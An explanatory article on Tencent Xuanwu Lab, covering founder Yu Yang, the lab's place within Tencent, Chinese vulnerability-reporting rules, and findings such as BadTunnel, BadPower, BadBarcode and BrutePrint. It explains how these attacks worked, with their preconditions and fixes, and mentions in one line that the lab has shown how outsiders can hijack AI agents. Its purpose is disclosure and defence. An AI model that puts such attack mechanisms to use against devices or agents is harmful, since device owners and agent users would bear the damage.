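# The founding, leadership and research of Tencent Xuanwu Lab

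## Who is Yu Yang, and how did Tencent Xuanwu Lab begin?

Tencent Xuanwu Lab (腾讯玄武实验室) is a security research team at Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging services WeChat and QQ. Its researchers look for flaws in software and hardware, report them to the makers and publish their findings. Most of these publications concern products that Tencent did not make, such as Windows, Apple's operating systems and Adobe's PDF reader. Yu Yang, who studied medicine and goes by "tombkeeper" or "TK" online, founded the lab in 2014. The lab's early publications dealt mainly with browsers and Windows. In August 2026 the top item on the lab's home page was its *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*, which gives test results for an AI system the lab built to find flaws autonomously.

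### What vulnerability researchers do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. On 29 December 2015, Tencent Xuanwu Lab published an advisory on a vulnerability in Microsoft's browsers, Internet Explorer and Edge. It was a use-after-free, in which a program mistakenly keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. If an attacker has since put their own data in that memory, the program acts on the attacker's data. A web page can deliver such data to a browser, so visiting a malicious page can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker runs commands on the visitor's machine over the network.

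To gain that power, an attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses it. Writing an exploit can be harder than finding the flaw, largely because of mitigations. These are protections that a system's makers build in so that flaws are hard to exploit even before anyone has found and fixed them. While some researchers hunt for individual flaws, Yu and others made their names by finding ways around mitigations. In one respect this matters more, because a single way around can make many different flaws usable again.

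Once a flaw becomes public, it normally receives a CVE number, a shared identifier that lets administrators tell when different reports describe the same flaw. The lab's July 2016 advisory on a flaw in the Pulse Secure desktop client lists both the lab's own number, XLAB-16-001, and the public one, CVE-2016-2408, and notes that a fix exists. The dangerous period is before the fix. An essay in War on the Rocks explains that a flaw at this stage is called a "zero-day" and that attackers prize it because they can use it before defences are in place.

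Many companies pay for this work through bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws or attack techniques. Some, including Tencent, also employ researchers full time. Tencent's apps run on phones, computers and browsers that other firms make, so a flaw in one of those can expose Tencent's users however carefully Tencent writes its own code. In *Bra Asks Tombkeeper*, an interview that Sam Ng published in English on DEV Community, Yu gave the further reason that attackers go where the value is, and large companies hold more data. Yu added that more than half of the lab's work directly serves Tencent's business. The interview is undated, but the news it discusses suggests the winter of 2020–21. Ng is a former general manager at Tencent Cloud, and the questions are friendly.

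### From medical school to NSFOCUS

Yu is the surname, so 于旸 is Yu Yang in Chinese order and Yang Yu in English order. English-language sources use both, sometimes for the same event. The lab uses "Yang Yu" in bylines.

Yu graduated from medical school, which led the hacker community to give him a nickname that Ng translates as "Saint Gynecologist". Yu told Ng that both medicine and security interested him as technology, but he gave up medicine because medical research requires extensive resources and security research requires only a computer. He also saw the two jobs as requiring similar thinking, since both begin with diagnosis.

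Little is documented about Yu's career before 2014. In his slides for *BadTunnel*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in the United States, Yu (2016) wrote that he entered the industry in 2002 and comes from Beijing. Ng's introduction lists an award from CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, for information security support at the Olympics, presumably the 2008 Beijing Games. By early 2014 Yu was working for NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company with its own research laboratory, and while there he won the prize that brought him attention outside China.

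### The Microsoft award of February 2014

Microsoft had opened its bounty programme on 26 June 2013. The largest of its three payments, up to $100,000, was for a "mitigation bypass", a new technique for getting past the protections in the latest version of Windows. Threatpost, a security news site, reported at the time that the technique had to be new and reliable, have reasonable requirements, and work on more than one memory flaw. It also had to apply to a high-risk program such as a browser or document reader, and to programs in user mode, which run outside the core of the operating system. It had to target the latest version of a Microsoft product. Microsoft evidently valued a method well above a single flaw, since the same programme paid at most $11,000 for a critical vulnerability in the test version of Internet Explorer 11.

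James Forshaw won Microsoft's first $100,000 bounty in October 2013. Yu won the second in February 2014, for three variants of a mitigation bypass. Microsoft added Yu's name to its online honour roll, and Katie Moussouris, who led security strategy there, announced the award on Twitter. Yu was then at NSFOCUS Security Labs, according to Neowin's *Microsoft awards another $100,000 bounty for finding a Windows 8.1 exploit*, which also mentions a tweet in which Yu seemed to hint at more reports to come. Neowin reported that Microsoft had by then paid $253,000 to seven researchers, so the two large prizes made up about four-fifths of the total.

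Forshaw's technique got past two protections, Data Execution Prevention (DEP) and Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR). DEP marks the areas of memory that hold data, and the processor won't run anything stored there, including instructions an attacker has inserted. Attackers usually get around this by combining fragments of code that the program already contains, but they need to know where those fragments are. ASLR makes them harder to find by placing the program's parts at random positions in memory, so an attacker generally has to defeat both protections.

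Yu's variants may also have defeated ASLR and DEP, but Threatpost names those two defenses only when describing Forshaw's work and adds that little was known about Yu's bypass. Neowin's phrase "variants on the Mitigation Bypass" suggests a relation to the earlier work but does not establish one.

Microsoft told Threatpost that "we learned something new that will help us build more robust defenses", but also that the work built on known bypass techniques. It still paid the maximum, which is a little odd because the rules required novelty. One plausible reason is that a defence that stops one form of an attack but lets three others through is incomplete, and its maker would want to know about all three.

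Yu later made a bigger claim about his winnings than these facts alone support. In the Black Hat slides he introduced himself as "The guy who make the most money from Microsoft Bounty Programs", but gave no sums. Ng introduced him as one of three winners worldwide of Microsoft's programme for bypasses and defences, and mentioned one grand prize of $100,000.

### The founding of the lab

*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a report on Chinese hacking contests for the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zürich, dates the lab to 2014 and describes it as Tencent's first security research laboratory. The report, whose text also circulates as CISO2CISO's *Chinas Offensive Cyber Ecosystem* (2024), cites Tencent's own website for this, so the year comes from the company itself.

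Other dates fit this account. The browser advisory of December 2015 is numbered XLAB-15-025. The lab's numbers consist of the year and a serial number, so this was apparently its 25th advisory of 2015, which suggests that the lab had been at work for some time. Tencent Keen Security Lab, the best known of Tencent's other research teams, says it was a team called Keen Team before it became a Tencent lab in January 2016, which is also consistent with the claim to be first.

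The Microsoft award suggests that Yu was at NSFOCUS in February 2014. If so, and if Yu founded the lab before the end of that year, Yu moved to Tencent within the ten months or so after February. Neither Benincasa nor Ng gives the month, and neither names the person at Tencent who recruited Yu or the lab's first members.

NSFOCUS's *Winning Streak* (2016), a press release issued on 4 February, conflicts with this account. It describes Yu and Yunhai Zhang as fellow NSFOCUS researchers on Microsoft's bounty list and credits Yu with $100,000. Six months later, at Black Hat, Yu was director of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Taken literally, the release would mean that Yu left NSFOCUS only in 2016 and that somebody else had run the Tencent lab until then.

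That is hard to reconcile with Ng's description of Yu as the founder. There is also weaker evidence against it in a post that Tencent Xuanwu Lab published on 4 January 2016, a month before the release. The post is about bypassing Control Flow Guard, a newer Windows mitigation that checks where a program is about to jump, and the writer thanks "TK", with a link to the tombkeeper account, for explaining the technique in conversation. This does not prove who employed Yu, since people also talk to friends at other companies. But the release gives no date for the $100,000, and it promoted NSFOCUS as the only company to appear on Microsoft's list three years running. More likely, the company's American office was still counting the 2014 prize, which Yu won as an NSFOCUS employee, and wrote as if nothing had changed since.

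Like Yu, Yuan Renguang went from NSFOCUS to heading a Tencent laboratory. Benincasa's report lists Yuan, a co-founder of NSFOCUS, as head of Tencent's Zhanlu Lab, which dates from 2016. The report does not cover whether one followed the other.

Xuanwu (玄武) is the tortoise entwined with a snake that represents the north among the four guardian animals of Chinese astronomy. The name Zhanlu also comes from legend, where it is a sword. Tencent may have chosen Xuanwu because an armoured animal that guards a quarter of the sky suits a security team, but this is a guess.

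A founding mission statement is also hard to find. The closest thing to a motto from the early years is the line on the last slide of Yu's 2016 talk, "To boldly go where no hacker has gone before", adapted from the opening of *Star Trek*. In his later interview with Ng, Yu described the principle more soberly as research driven by value and oriented to practice. That interview took place at least six years after the founding, so his description may not reflect what Tencent intended in 2014.

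### Yu's place in the lab since then

Yu is on record as the lab's director in August 2016. In the 2020–21 interview, Ng addressed him as the team's leader. Yu said he was the oldest person in the lab and still took part in its research. He had done the preliminary work for a study of fast chargers himself. When the team later reported that it was getting nowhere, he told them that they had succeeded and only needed to adjust their technical approach.

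The latest dated record of Yu at Tencent Xuanwu Lab is a post of 10 November 2025 about a flaw in gnark, a cryptography library, which the lab published under the names of Guancheng Li, Xiaolin Zhang and Yang Yu. Yu therefore still belonged to the lab at that date, but the byline doesn't give ranks, so it doesn't show whether he still ran it. Other researchers signed the posts of February 2026, but this is weak evidence of any change, because directors do not sign most of what their teams publish. The interview with Ng remains the last clear evidence of Yu as leader.

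### Defence as a contest against time

In the same interview, Yu gave his fullest public account of how security work should be done. Ng reminded him of a line he had once quoted from the martial-arts novelist Woon Swee Oan, that nobody, however skilled, can hold off an assassin who is patient and ruthless enough and picks the right moment. Ng asked whether that meant every system has flaws.

Yu answered that people assess a system's security as it stands today, while an attacker still succeeds by breaking in three months or two years from now. In that time, somebody may discover a new vulnerability or invent a new method of attack, or the attacker may get in through a supplier. Yu therefore thinks reaching a high level of security at a given moment is easier than maintaining it for years.

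BadTunnel, the subject of the 2016 talk, is a good example from the lab's own work. It was a way to hijack the network traffic of Windows machines, and according to Yu it worked on every version back to Windows 95. Someone had found a new way to combine features those systems already had, so an assessment in any earlier year would have missed the attack.

Yu's answer to Ng leaves out that defenders can also use time to their advantage. Microsoft fixed BadTunnel in June 2016, before Yu's talk. The mitigation bounty rested on the same idea, that a company can pay to learn about an attack technique early and block it before criminals come to depend on it. Yu's argument is strongest as a criticism of testing a system once and calling it secure, and weaker as a claim that the attacker must eventually win.

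He applied the same reasoning to quantum computers, which could one day break widely used encryption such as RSA. An attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Systems therefore have to switch to quantum-resistant encryption well before then, so that any data an attacker has stored is of little use by the time anyone can read it. Yu saw no cause for alarm, since researchers already had many alternatives.

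Yu declined to say how much protection is enough. He said the need depends on how much a target interests attackers, not on its size, so a small cryptocurrency business may face a serious threat. He did say that Chinese companies spend a smaller share of their IT budgets on security than Western ones. When Ng raised the case of a woman in Chengdu whose name, address and identity number had spread online after a COVID-19 diagnosis, Yu first blamed management and the people who leaked the data, then asked why they could see so much of it. He pointed out that ride-hailing drivers used to see passengers' phone numbers and no longer do.

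Yu also told Ng that many IT jobs can be split into steps, like factory work, but that security often requires an understanding of the whole system, so he considers veteran engineers irreplaceable. He expected the following decade's security problems to come from 5G, connected devices and AI, because the field follows whatever technology people adopt.

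## Where does the lab sit inside Tencent, and whom does it work for?

For most of its history, Xuanwu Lab has belonged to Tencent Security, the part of Tencent that sells security products to other companies. A separate Security Platform Department protects Tencent's own systems and has its own research teams. But Yu says that most of Xuanwu's work is for Tencent itself, and that the public sees little of it.

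### The "seven labs"

Tencent began working on security because criminals were stealing its users' QQ accounts and selling the virtual money in them, according to *腾讯安全20年“破茧”之路* (2020), a sympathetic history by the Chinese technology outlet techweb. From 2005 Tencent added protections for passwords and file transfers and released a tool called QQ Doctor, and in 2012 it finished its own antivirus engine. It began recruiting well-known researchers later, as mobile payments gave thieves more to attack.

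In 2016, when Xuanwu was about two years old, Tencent grouped it with the company's other research teams. Benincasa calls the group the Tencent United Security Laboratory and describes it as the research division of Tencent Security. Techweb's history includes a photograph from the same year of the heads of the "seven security labs" and names three of the star recruits: Yu, Wu Shi of Keen Team, and Yuan Renguang.

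When Benincasa published his report in June 2024, two pages on Tencent's website each listed seven security labs, but only four names were on both. The pages named ten labs in all, and Benincasa estimated that between seven and ten were active. In May 2026, Tencent Cloud's *Security Expert Service* was still advertising penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a customer's systems to find weak points, by staff from "Tencent's seven security labs". By then, Tencent was probably using the phrase mainly as a brand.

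### The move to the cloud business

On 30 September 2018 Tencent announced its first company-wide overhaul in six years. It had just reported its first fall in quarterly profit in 13 years and wanted more business customers, according to Caixin's *Tencent Refocuses on Business Customers in Major Overhaul* (2018). Tencent kept four of its seven business groups and dissolved the Social Network, Mobile Internet and Online Media groups. Asia Times reported that their teams went to other parts of the company, which now included a Cloud and Smart Industries Group.

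Tencent Security ended up in that new group. In September 2020 the group's head, Tang Daosheng, and Tencent vice-president Ding Ke spoke at the summit where Tencent Security launched a set of cloud protections, according to Huanqiu's *CSS聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系*. A later reshuffle of the group made Ding president of Tencent Security. 勃潺's *腾讯To B业务构架再升级* dates the reshuffle to 14 May, and its contents suggest the year was 2021.

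None of these announcements named Xuanwu. But if the lab belonged to Tencent Security, and Tencent Security belonged to the cloud group, then the lab was part of the cloud group too, at least in 2021. Its position before the overhaul is less clear. It was most likely in one of the three dissolved groups, since their teams had to be reassigned, though Tencent could also have moved the labs out of a group that survived.

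The move brought the labs closer to paying customers. Techweb reported that by January 2020 Tencent had formed a group of more than 300 people from the seven labs and the Security Platform Department to study the security of its cloud platform from the hardware up. The group's findings went into the cloud services Tencent sold.

### The shorter name

Tencent Xuanwu Lab signed a post on 1 August 2025 as "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab". Five days later it used the byline "Tencent Xuanwu Lab", as it did in its later signed posts up to February 2026.

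The body of the 1 August post already uses the short name, so both names were in use at the same time, and the new byline doesn't establish that the lab left Tencent Security that week. Deng's *Chinese tech giant Tencent restructures AI product portfolio as competition heats up* described a reorganisation in early 2025, but that brought consumer apps such as QQ Browser into the cloud group and came months before the byline changed. Tencent doesn't appear to have explained the new name, and it is unclear to whom the lab reported in 2025 and 2026.

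### The sister teams

Tencent Keen Security Lab, formerly Keen Team, is also part of Tencent Security. It became known for hacking contests and then for its work on cars, and Benincasa lists Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota models among those it worked on. Yunding Lab studies the cloud, and in October 2020 it published a forecast of nine trends in cloud security, which China Daily covered in *Tencent lab publishes report on cloud security* (He, 2020). Tianma Lab works on satellite networks.

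The Security Platform Department is a different organisation. Its general manager in 2018 was Yong Yang, a different person from Yu Yang, according to a speaker page for a security conference that year (HITB, *Yong Yang*). He had founded the Tencent Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Tencent's products, and was also a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, so the department and the cloud business shared at least one senior manager. The department's Blade Team is known mainly for Magellan, a group of flaws it found in the widely used SQLite database software in 2018.

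Zhuque Lab is the team whose work comes closest to Xuanwu's. It is also named after one of the four guardian animals, the vermilion bird of the south, but Tencent set it up under the Security Platform Department, in 2019. Its subject is AI security, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us*.

Both labs now study AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can run commands or edit files on their own. In April 2026 Tencent Zhuque Lab reported a scan of 50,000 "skills", the add-ons that give agents new abilities, and in June it released a free kit for testing agents before launch. Xuanwu has shown how outsiders can hijack agents. Both labs also look for flaws in ordinary software. Zhuque's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) came out while Xuanwu was developing Atuin, its own automated system for finding them. Zhuque also builds a detector for AI-generated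 text and images, a subject that does not appear on Xuanwu's home page. It is unclear how the two labs divide the rest of the work, and they may simply compete.

### Sixty per cent out of sight

Yu told Ng that about 60% of the lab's work directly serves Tencent's business and about 40% is for society. He said outsiders generally can't see the work for Tencent, because of the nature of security work. The lab's publications therefore mostly show its work for society.

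The division can't be very sharp, since Tencent's users also benefit when other companies fix their products. Yu gave no basis for the figures, which may only be a manager's estimate.

In a January 2024 post, Tencent Xuanwu Lab wrote that it had several times helped Tencent finish in the top three in national attack-and-defence drills, in which teams of attackers test organisations' defences. In the same post, the lab introduced a tool that uses a language model to investigate alerts from the security software on a company's computers. Customers could run the tool on their own premises, so it was closer to a product than to research.

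Yu's 60/40 estimate comes from an interview from about the winter of 2020–21. He doesn't seem to have given a newer one, and the lab's turn to AI since then could have changed the proportions in either direction.

### Staff and the choice of projects

Most members joined straight from university, Yu told Ng, and their average age was under 30. Tencent spotted such people early through efforts like TCTF, a hacking contest open to students, and techweb described a chain from finding talent to training and using it. Xuanwu did not require experience in the subject being studied. Some members who worked on its fast-charger study had never worked with hardware before they joined.

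Tencent has published no headcount for the lab. The 300 or so researchers of 2020 averaged about 40 for each of the seven labs and the Security Platform Department, but nothing suggests that they were spread evenly. An anonymous source told Benincasa that some teams at Qihoo 360, a rival Chinese security company, had more than 40 members. The only newer evidence is the bylines on the lab's Chinese blog. Its six signed posts between August 2025 and February 2026 carry six names, and one researcher, Guancheng Li, signed five of the posts. This count leaves out people whose work stays inside Tencent, so six is a minimum and probably far below the true figure.

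Yu said that when the lab picks a subject, it considers the value to Tencent and to society, and then whether the project can succeed. He called that early feasibility check the most important step. The lab then reviews projects regularly and stops those that aren't making progress.

Yu said the lab had chosen the wrong direction only "0.5" times since its founding. The half was a project that fell short of its goal, after which the team published an explanation of why the idea could not work. Other researchers found the explanation useful, and a paper at a leading conference cited it. Publishing failures is good practice and should be more common, but the score is generous. A lab that screens projects this carefully may also reject risky ideas that would have succeeded, and a count of wrong directions cannot include those.

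### What Chinese law requires

The lab also has obligations to the Chinese state. Benincasa notes that the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires Tencent, like every company in China, to give the security agencies technical support and assistance.

A narrower set of rules, the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The regulations encourage researchers to report flaws to the state but do not require them to. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and they may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

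These rules apply to Tencent both as a maker of software and as a finder of flaws. If Xuanwu finds a flaw in WeChat, Tencent, as the maker, has two days to report it. If the lab finds one in Windows, it may tell Microsoft, but it may not take it to a foreign contest run by anyone else.

That route had closed earlier. In 2016 and 2017, Xuanwu competed at Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams win money by breaking into current products. It failed in the first year and finished in the top five in the second. In 2018, Benincasa writes, Beijing barred Chinese teams from such contests abroad. The domestic contests that replaced them have since added Chinese electric cars, phones and computers to their targets. Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2025) that this fits Beijing's aim of relying less on foreign suppliers. That aim gives the government a defensive reason to keep its best researchers at home,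 as well as an offensive one.

### What analysts infer, and what is known of Xuanwu

The dispute is over how the state uses what it learns. Benincasa argues that the Chinese system gives the security agencies "exclusive access" to zero-days that civilian researchers find, drawing on earlier work for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on how such flaws reach the military and the intelligence services. In *From World Champions to State Assets* (2024), he adds that China depends on a fairly small pool of elite researchers for this, which would make labs like Tencent's important. According to a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, security teams at Tencent and other companies trace back to the patriotic hackers of earlier decades, and such skills "likely" help state hacking groups. These three sources are not independent, since Benincasa wrote two of them and the RUSI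 commentary presents a report from the same Zürich centre.

Chinese labs also report flaws to the makers of the affected products, who then fix them, so "exclusive" is too strong as a general description. The more defensible worry is that the state learns of a flaw early and can use it before the fix arrives. Benincasa does not accuse the researchers themselves of working for the state. He defines "civilian hackers" as people who take part in contests and bounties without aiming to work for the state.

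His most concrete example is a serious flaw that Qihoo 360 was the first to discover. In 2018, a month before the flaw became public, it was used by a hacking group that worked as a contractor for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Qihoo handed the flaw over, since two parties can find the same flaw separately. That happened to Xuanwu in June 2020, when its advisory on a flaw in Apache Shiro, a security framework for Java programs, credited an outsider who had reported it independently.

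Benincasa offers no such case for Tencent, but he reports that the company is a top-tier supporter of a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security. That rank depends on how many flaws a company submits, and he doesn't break down Tencent's submissions by lab. He credits the Tianma lab with awards in 2022 and 2023 from another national database but mentions none for Xuanwu.

He does show that Xuanwu reported flaws to foreign companies, sending Microsoft and Apple more zero-day reports than any other Tencent team between 2017 and 2020. Yu also has formal ties to the state. Ng lists him as a member of a cybersecurity advisory group under the industry ministry, a committee on cryptography standards and another on university teaching. Senior researchers in many countries might hold similar posts, and Yu's are not evidence that the lab passes flaws to the state.

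After 2020 Tencent reported fewer flaws to Google and Microsoft. The lab's Chinese blog published nothing between 21 June 2021 and 5 December 2023, a gap that began ten weeks before the regulations took effect. The regulations may have contributed, but the lab's advisories had been dwindling for years. They were numbered up to at least 25 in 2015, while the blog has only two from 2020. The lab also kept publishing elsewhere, including a paper on fingerprint sensors at an American conference in 2023, so a change in what it researched could explain much of the decline.

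The Chinese government says the regulations are meant to bring order to the reporting and repair of flaws and to reduce security risks. Benincasa's account of Tencent includes no reply from the company, and Yu spoke to Ng before the rules existed. The most pointed Chinese comment Benincasa quotes, from Qihoo 360 head Zhou Hongyi, supports the analysts more than it rebuts them. Zhou argued in 2017 that flaws should count as national strategic assets and that the people who find them should stay in China.

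Xuanwu has continued to report flaws to product makers under the new rules. In January 2026 the lab announced a serious flaw in an add-on for ComfyUI, a tool for building AI workflows, after reporting it to the developers and waiting for the fix. The regulations allow disclosure after a fix, and they encourage researchers to report flaws to the ministry as well.

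## What did the lab study before AI, and when did it turn to hardware?

Xuanwu was already studying barcode scanners in 2015, about a year after its founding, and it never stopped looking for flaws in ordinary software. Its best-known findings suggest a later move from software to hardware because they involved Windows in 2016, phone chargers in 2020 and fingerprint readers in 2023.

| Date | What the lab studied | Kind of target |
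|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Barcode scanners (BadBarcode) | Device |
| December 2015 to November 2016 | Browsers and Windows mitigations | Software |
| June 2016 | Windows networking (BadTunnel) | Software |
| Late 2017 to 2018 | Under-display fingerprint readers | Device |
| January 2018 | Android apps (app cloning) | Software |
| July 2020 | Fast chargers (BadPower) | Device |
| January 2021 | macOS and iOS (CVE-2020-9971) | Software |
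| May and August 2023 | Phone fingerprint systems (BrutePrint, InfinityGauntlet) | Device |
| August 2025 | Mobile and Wi-Fi networks (LenOracle) | Network protocols |

### Barcode scanners

Many barcode scanners pass what they read to a computer as if somebody had typed it. A specially made barcode can therefore enter commands as well as product numbers. The lab called this attack BadBarcode. An attacker had to show the barcode to a scanner whose computer would act on the keystrokes.

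In answers printed in CnTechPost's *Tencent reveals major quick-charge vulnerability affecting hundreds of millions of devices* (2020), the lab said it had found BadBarcode in 2015 in scanners' firmware, the software built into them. By then the problem was a decade or two old and hard to get rid of. The lab said it had spent the next five years helping Chinese scanner makers detect and fix it, so that newly made scanners were safe, though that assurance doesn't cover the scanners already in shops.

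"Hardware" describes this research only loosely. The lab also traced its later findings on fingerprint readers and chargers to firmware, so the main change was where the software ran.

### BadTunnel and a failed assumption

BadTunnel concerned how Windows computers find each other by name. Windows includes an old set of networking services called NetBIOS, one of which turns a computer's name into a network address. DNS, the system that finds websites, does the same job with the same message format, but it is better protected against false answers. A computer sending a DNS query picks a random port (a numbered channel for traffic) and a random transaction number, and a forger has to guess both. NetBIOS name queries always use port 137, and their transaction numbers are sequential.

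In his slides, Yu called this design understandable. NetBIOS naming was meant only for local networks, where a computer broadcasts its query and every other machine receives it, so random numbers seemed unnecessary. But the assumption that nobody outside the local network could reply was wrong.

Windows itself gave outsiders that position. When a computer tried to open a shared folder at an internet address and failed, Windows sent the address a diagnostic query. The query revealed the current transaction number, because diagnostic and name queries shared one counter. It also let outsiders send messages back through firewalls and home routers, which have to let replies through and could not tell a reply from an unrelated message because both sides used port 137.

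The outsider could then send a false answer to a later name query. The most useful name to fake was "WPAD", which Windows looks up to find its proxy settings. Whoever controls those settings can send the victim's web traffic through their own machine. Yu added that an attacker might also run programs on the victim's computer, but only with a separate tool that passes off malicious files as software updates.

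The victim first had to open a malicious file or link, and the network had to let traffic on port 137 out to the internet. A company that blocked the port at its boundary was protected from outside attackers. These conditions limited the "Big Brother power" Yu boasted of over every version of Windows since Windows 95.

The problem lasted about 21 years because each feature worked as its designers intended, so a search for coding mistakes would probably have missed it. Microsoft's June 2016 fix stopped Windows from sending the diagnostic query after a failed attempt to open a folder and from using NetBIOS to look up WPAD. For Windows XP and other versions that no longer received updates, Yu suggested turning off NetBIOS over TCP/IP.

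### Software work before and after 2016

Much of the lab's other early work was on mitigations, the subject of Yu's Microsoft award. Windows normally raises an error when a program tries to write to protected memory or run code from memory meant for data. In April 2016 the lab described special cases in how Windows handles these errors that let an attacker do both. The attacker would still need a separate flaw to use them. In November three of the lab's researchers published an analysis of Return Flow Guard, a mitigation that Microsoft had added to a test version of Windows 10 less than four weeks earlier.

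Others studied what a browser shows its user. One researcher told Google in June 2016 that Chrome on Apple's iOS could display a false web address. In 2018 the lab published a way to imitate, in Apple products, any domain containing the letter "d". Both flaws would help a thief with a fake login page, but the victim would still have to visit the page and enter a password.

In January 2018 the lab disclosed "app cloning", a weakness in Android apps that let an attacker copy a victim's account to another phone. Ke Liu of the lab wrote in September 2019 about a flaw in Adobe's PDF reader that had remained for six years because Adobe had not completely fixed a similar one in 2013. In June 2020 the lab issued advisories on two widely used Java frameworks, Dubbo and Shiro. The charger research came out less than a month later, so the lab was working on software and hardware at the same time.

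In January 2021, Zhipeng Huo described CVE-2020-9971, a logic flaw in launchd, which starts and manages other programs on macOS and iOS. Huo wrote that the flaw gave high privileges every time, even to an app in the most restricted sandbox, which limits what the app can access. The attacker already had to be running code on the device, for example through a malicious app. Huo expected the flaw to work on versions before macOS Big Sur and iOS 13.5.

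Yu also told Ng about a flaw that gave full control of a MacBook Air with Apple's M1 chip within seconds. Like Huo's, it affected both macOS and iOS, but the two flaws were probably different, because the M1 machines came with Big Sur, which Huo's description excludes.

### The under-display fingerprint reader

The lab found its next major device flaw in late 2017, when phone makers were just starting to put fingerprint readers under the screen. These readers could mistake the trace left by an earlier touch for a finger, a problem the lab called "residual reuse".

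The attacker needed physical access to the phone, and the owner's print had to still be on the right part of the glass. Slides for *InfinityGauntlet*, a later paper from the lab, list a "residual replay attack" that was shown at the GeekPwn hacking contest in 2018 and required a print on the sensing area. The slides don't credit anyone, but the name and date suggest it was the same attack.

The lab told CnTechPost that it had helped the industry solve the problem at its source, so every phone with an under-display reader contained its contribution. It gave no evidence for this broad claim. Its comparison with BadBarcode is more convincing: a manufacturer can fix a new component before selling millions of them, but a flaw found after ten or twenty years is already widespread.

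### BadPower in numbers

An ordinary USB supply provides 5 volts at 2 amps, or 10 watts. Fast chargers can supply up to 20 volts and 5 amps, or 100 watts, according to Halfacree in *"BadPower" Attack Leverages High-Speed USB Charging to Damage Devices, Start Fires*. A device that can only take 5 volts is safe on such a charger because the two first exchange data through the cable, and the charger stays at 5 volts unless the device supports more.

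The charger's firmware controls this decision. Some makers let the firmware be rewritten through the charging port without properly checking who was rewriting it. Others left memory flaws in the code that handles the negotiation. An attacker who replaced the firmware could make the charger agree to 5 volts and then deliver 20.

Quadrupling the voltage across a simple load, such as a heating wire, also quadruples the current, so the power rises sixteenfold. Electronic circuits are less predictable, but a chip built for 5 volts can break down at 20.

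Hackaday's *BadPower Vulnerability In Fast Chargers Might Make Phones Halt And Catch Fire* describes the lab's demonstration, in which a device disguised as a phone altered a charger connected to a voltmeter. The charger then supplied 5 volts for a few seconds before jumping to nearly 20. The team plugged in two identical magnifying glasses with built-in lights. A chip in one went up in smoke, and the other gave off sparks.

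Paganini (2020) reported in *BadPower attack could burn your device through fast charging* that the lab tested 35 of the 234 fast-charging products it counted on the market. Eighteen were vulnerable to attack. They came from eight brands, which the published results did not name, and used nine models of charging chip. Eleven could be attacked from an ordinary phone or laptop, while attacking the other seven required special equipment.

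About half of the 35 chargers tested were vulnerable, but the lab doesn't appear to have explained how it chose them, so this is not a reliable estimate for the whole market. The lab also estimated "conservatively" that hundreds of millions of devices were affected, but did not show its calculation.

For the attacks the lab called remote, the attacker first had to break into a phone or laptop by other means. The owner still had to connect that device to a vulnerable charger by cable, and somebody then had to use the charger on a device that could not take the extra voltage. An attacker with special equipment could skip the break-in but needed physical access to the charger.

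The overload usually destroyed chips in the receiving device, though a few well-protected devices were unharmed. Fire was possible but much less common, and Halfacree mentions one small fire. The lab burned out a smartphone in its first phone test, then stopped testing phones because they were expensive. In one damaged device, it found that a broken chip now connected the two poles of the lithium battery with a resistance of tens of ohms. At about 4 volts, roughly a tenth of an amp would flow. That would drain the battery and produce some heat, but the current would be far smaller than in a direct short circuit.

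The lab advised manufacturers to strictly verify firmware updates made through the USB port or remove the feature, and to check the firmware for common flaws. It also proposed adding fuses and addressing the problem in China's fast-charging standard. It advised users not to lend out their chargers or use fast chargers with devices that don't support fast charging, because those devices tend to have weaker overload protection.

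New firmware could repair most affected chargers. The lab found that at least 18 of 34 chip makers sold chips whose firmware could be updated in the finished product, though not all of those chips were necessarily vulnerable. An update feature is dangerous if anyone can use it, but without one, a maker may have no practical way to repair a charger it has already sold.

The lab reported BadPower to CNVD, a Chinese vulnerability database, on 27 March 2020 and published it on 16 July. The lab named Xiaomi and the charger maker Anker as partners in the research and said future products would include "Xuanwu" security testing. It therefore had some commercial interest in the subject, though this doesn't undermine the test results.

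Yu said he did the groundwork on the project for a team partly new to hardware, which suggests that the lab moved people between subjects rather than having a separate hardware department. The lab told CnTechPost that few other teams concentrated on design flaws. That focus fits BadTunnel and BadPower well, but not the flaws in PDF readers and Java frameworks.

### BrutePrint

A phone's fingerprint reader accepts any print that is similar enough to a stored one, so a stranger's finger will occasionally work. The usual standard allows one false match in 50,000. If the phone allows five attempts, each using a single image, before it asks for a passcode, a stranger's chance is about one in 10,000. Chen and He (2023) showed in *BrutePrint* that an attacker could get around the limit on many phones and keep guessing. Yu Chen worked at the lab, and Yiling He of Zhejiang University did the work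 as an intern there.

They found two weaknesses. Phones often take several images during one attempt, and many cancel the attempt without counting it if a technical error occurs. By causing an error at the right moment, an attacker could test images without using up attempts. Some phones also kept comparing fingerprints during a lockout, and an attacker could tell from small differences in their behaviour whether a print had matched.

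To feed in the images, the attacker also had to take off the phone's back cover and place a circuit board between the fingerprint sensor and the processor for several hours. The equipment cost about $15, but each phone model needed its own connector. The attacker needed a collection of other people's fingerprints too. A neural network altered these to resemble images from the phone's sensor.

Chen and He tested ten phones. The eight from Xiaomi, Vivo, OPPO, OnePlus, Samsung and Huawei allowed unlimited guesses and accepted substituted images, so the attack could be used to unlock the phone, make payments and open private files. The two iPhones allowed 15 attempts instead of five, but they encrypted the sensor data, so the attack failed. Seven of the eight vulnerable phones had under-display readers, so the earlier fix for residual reuse had not made such readers safe in general.

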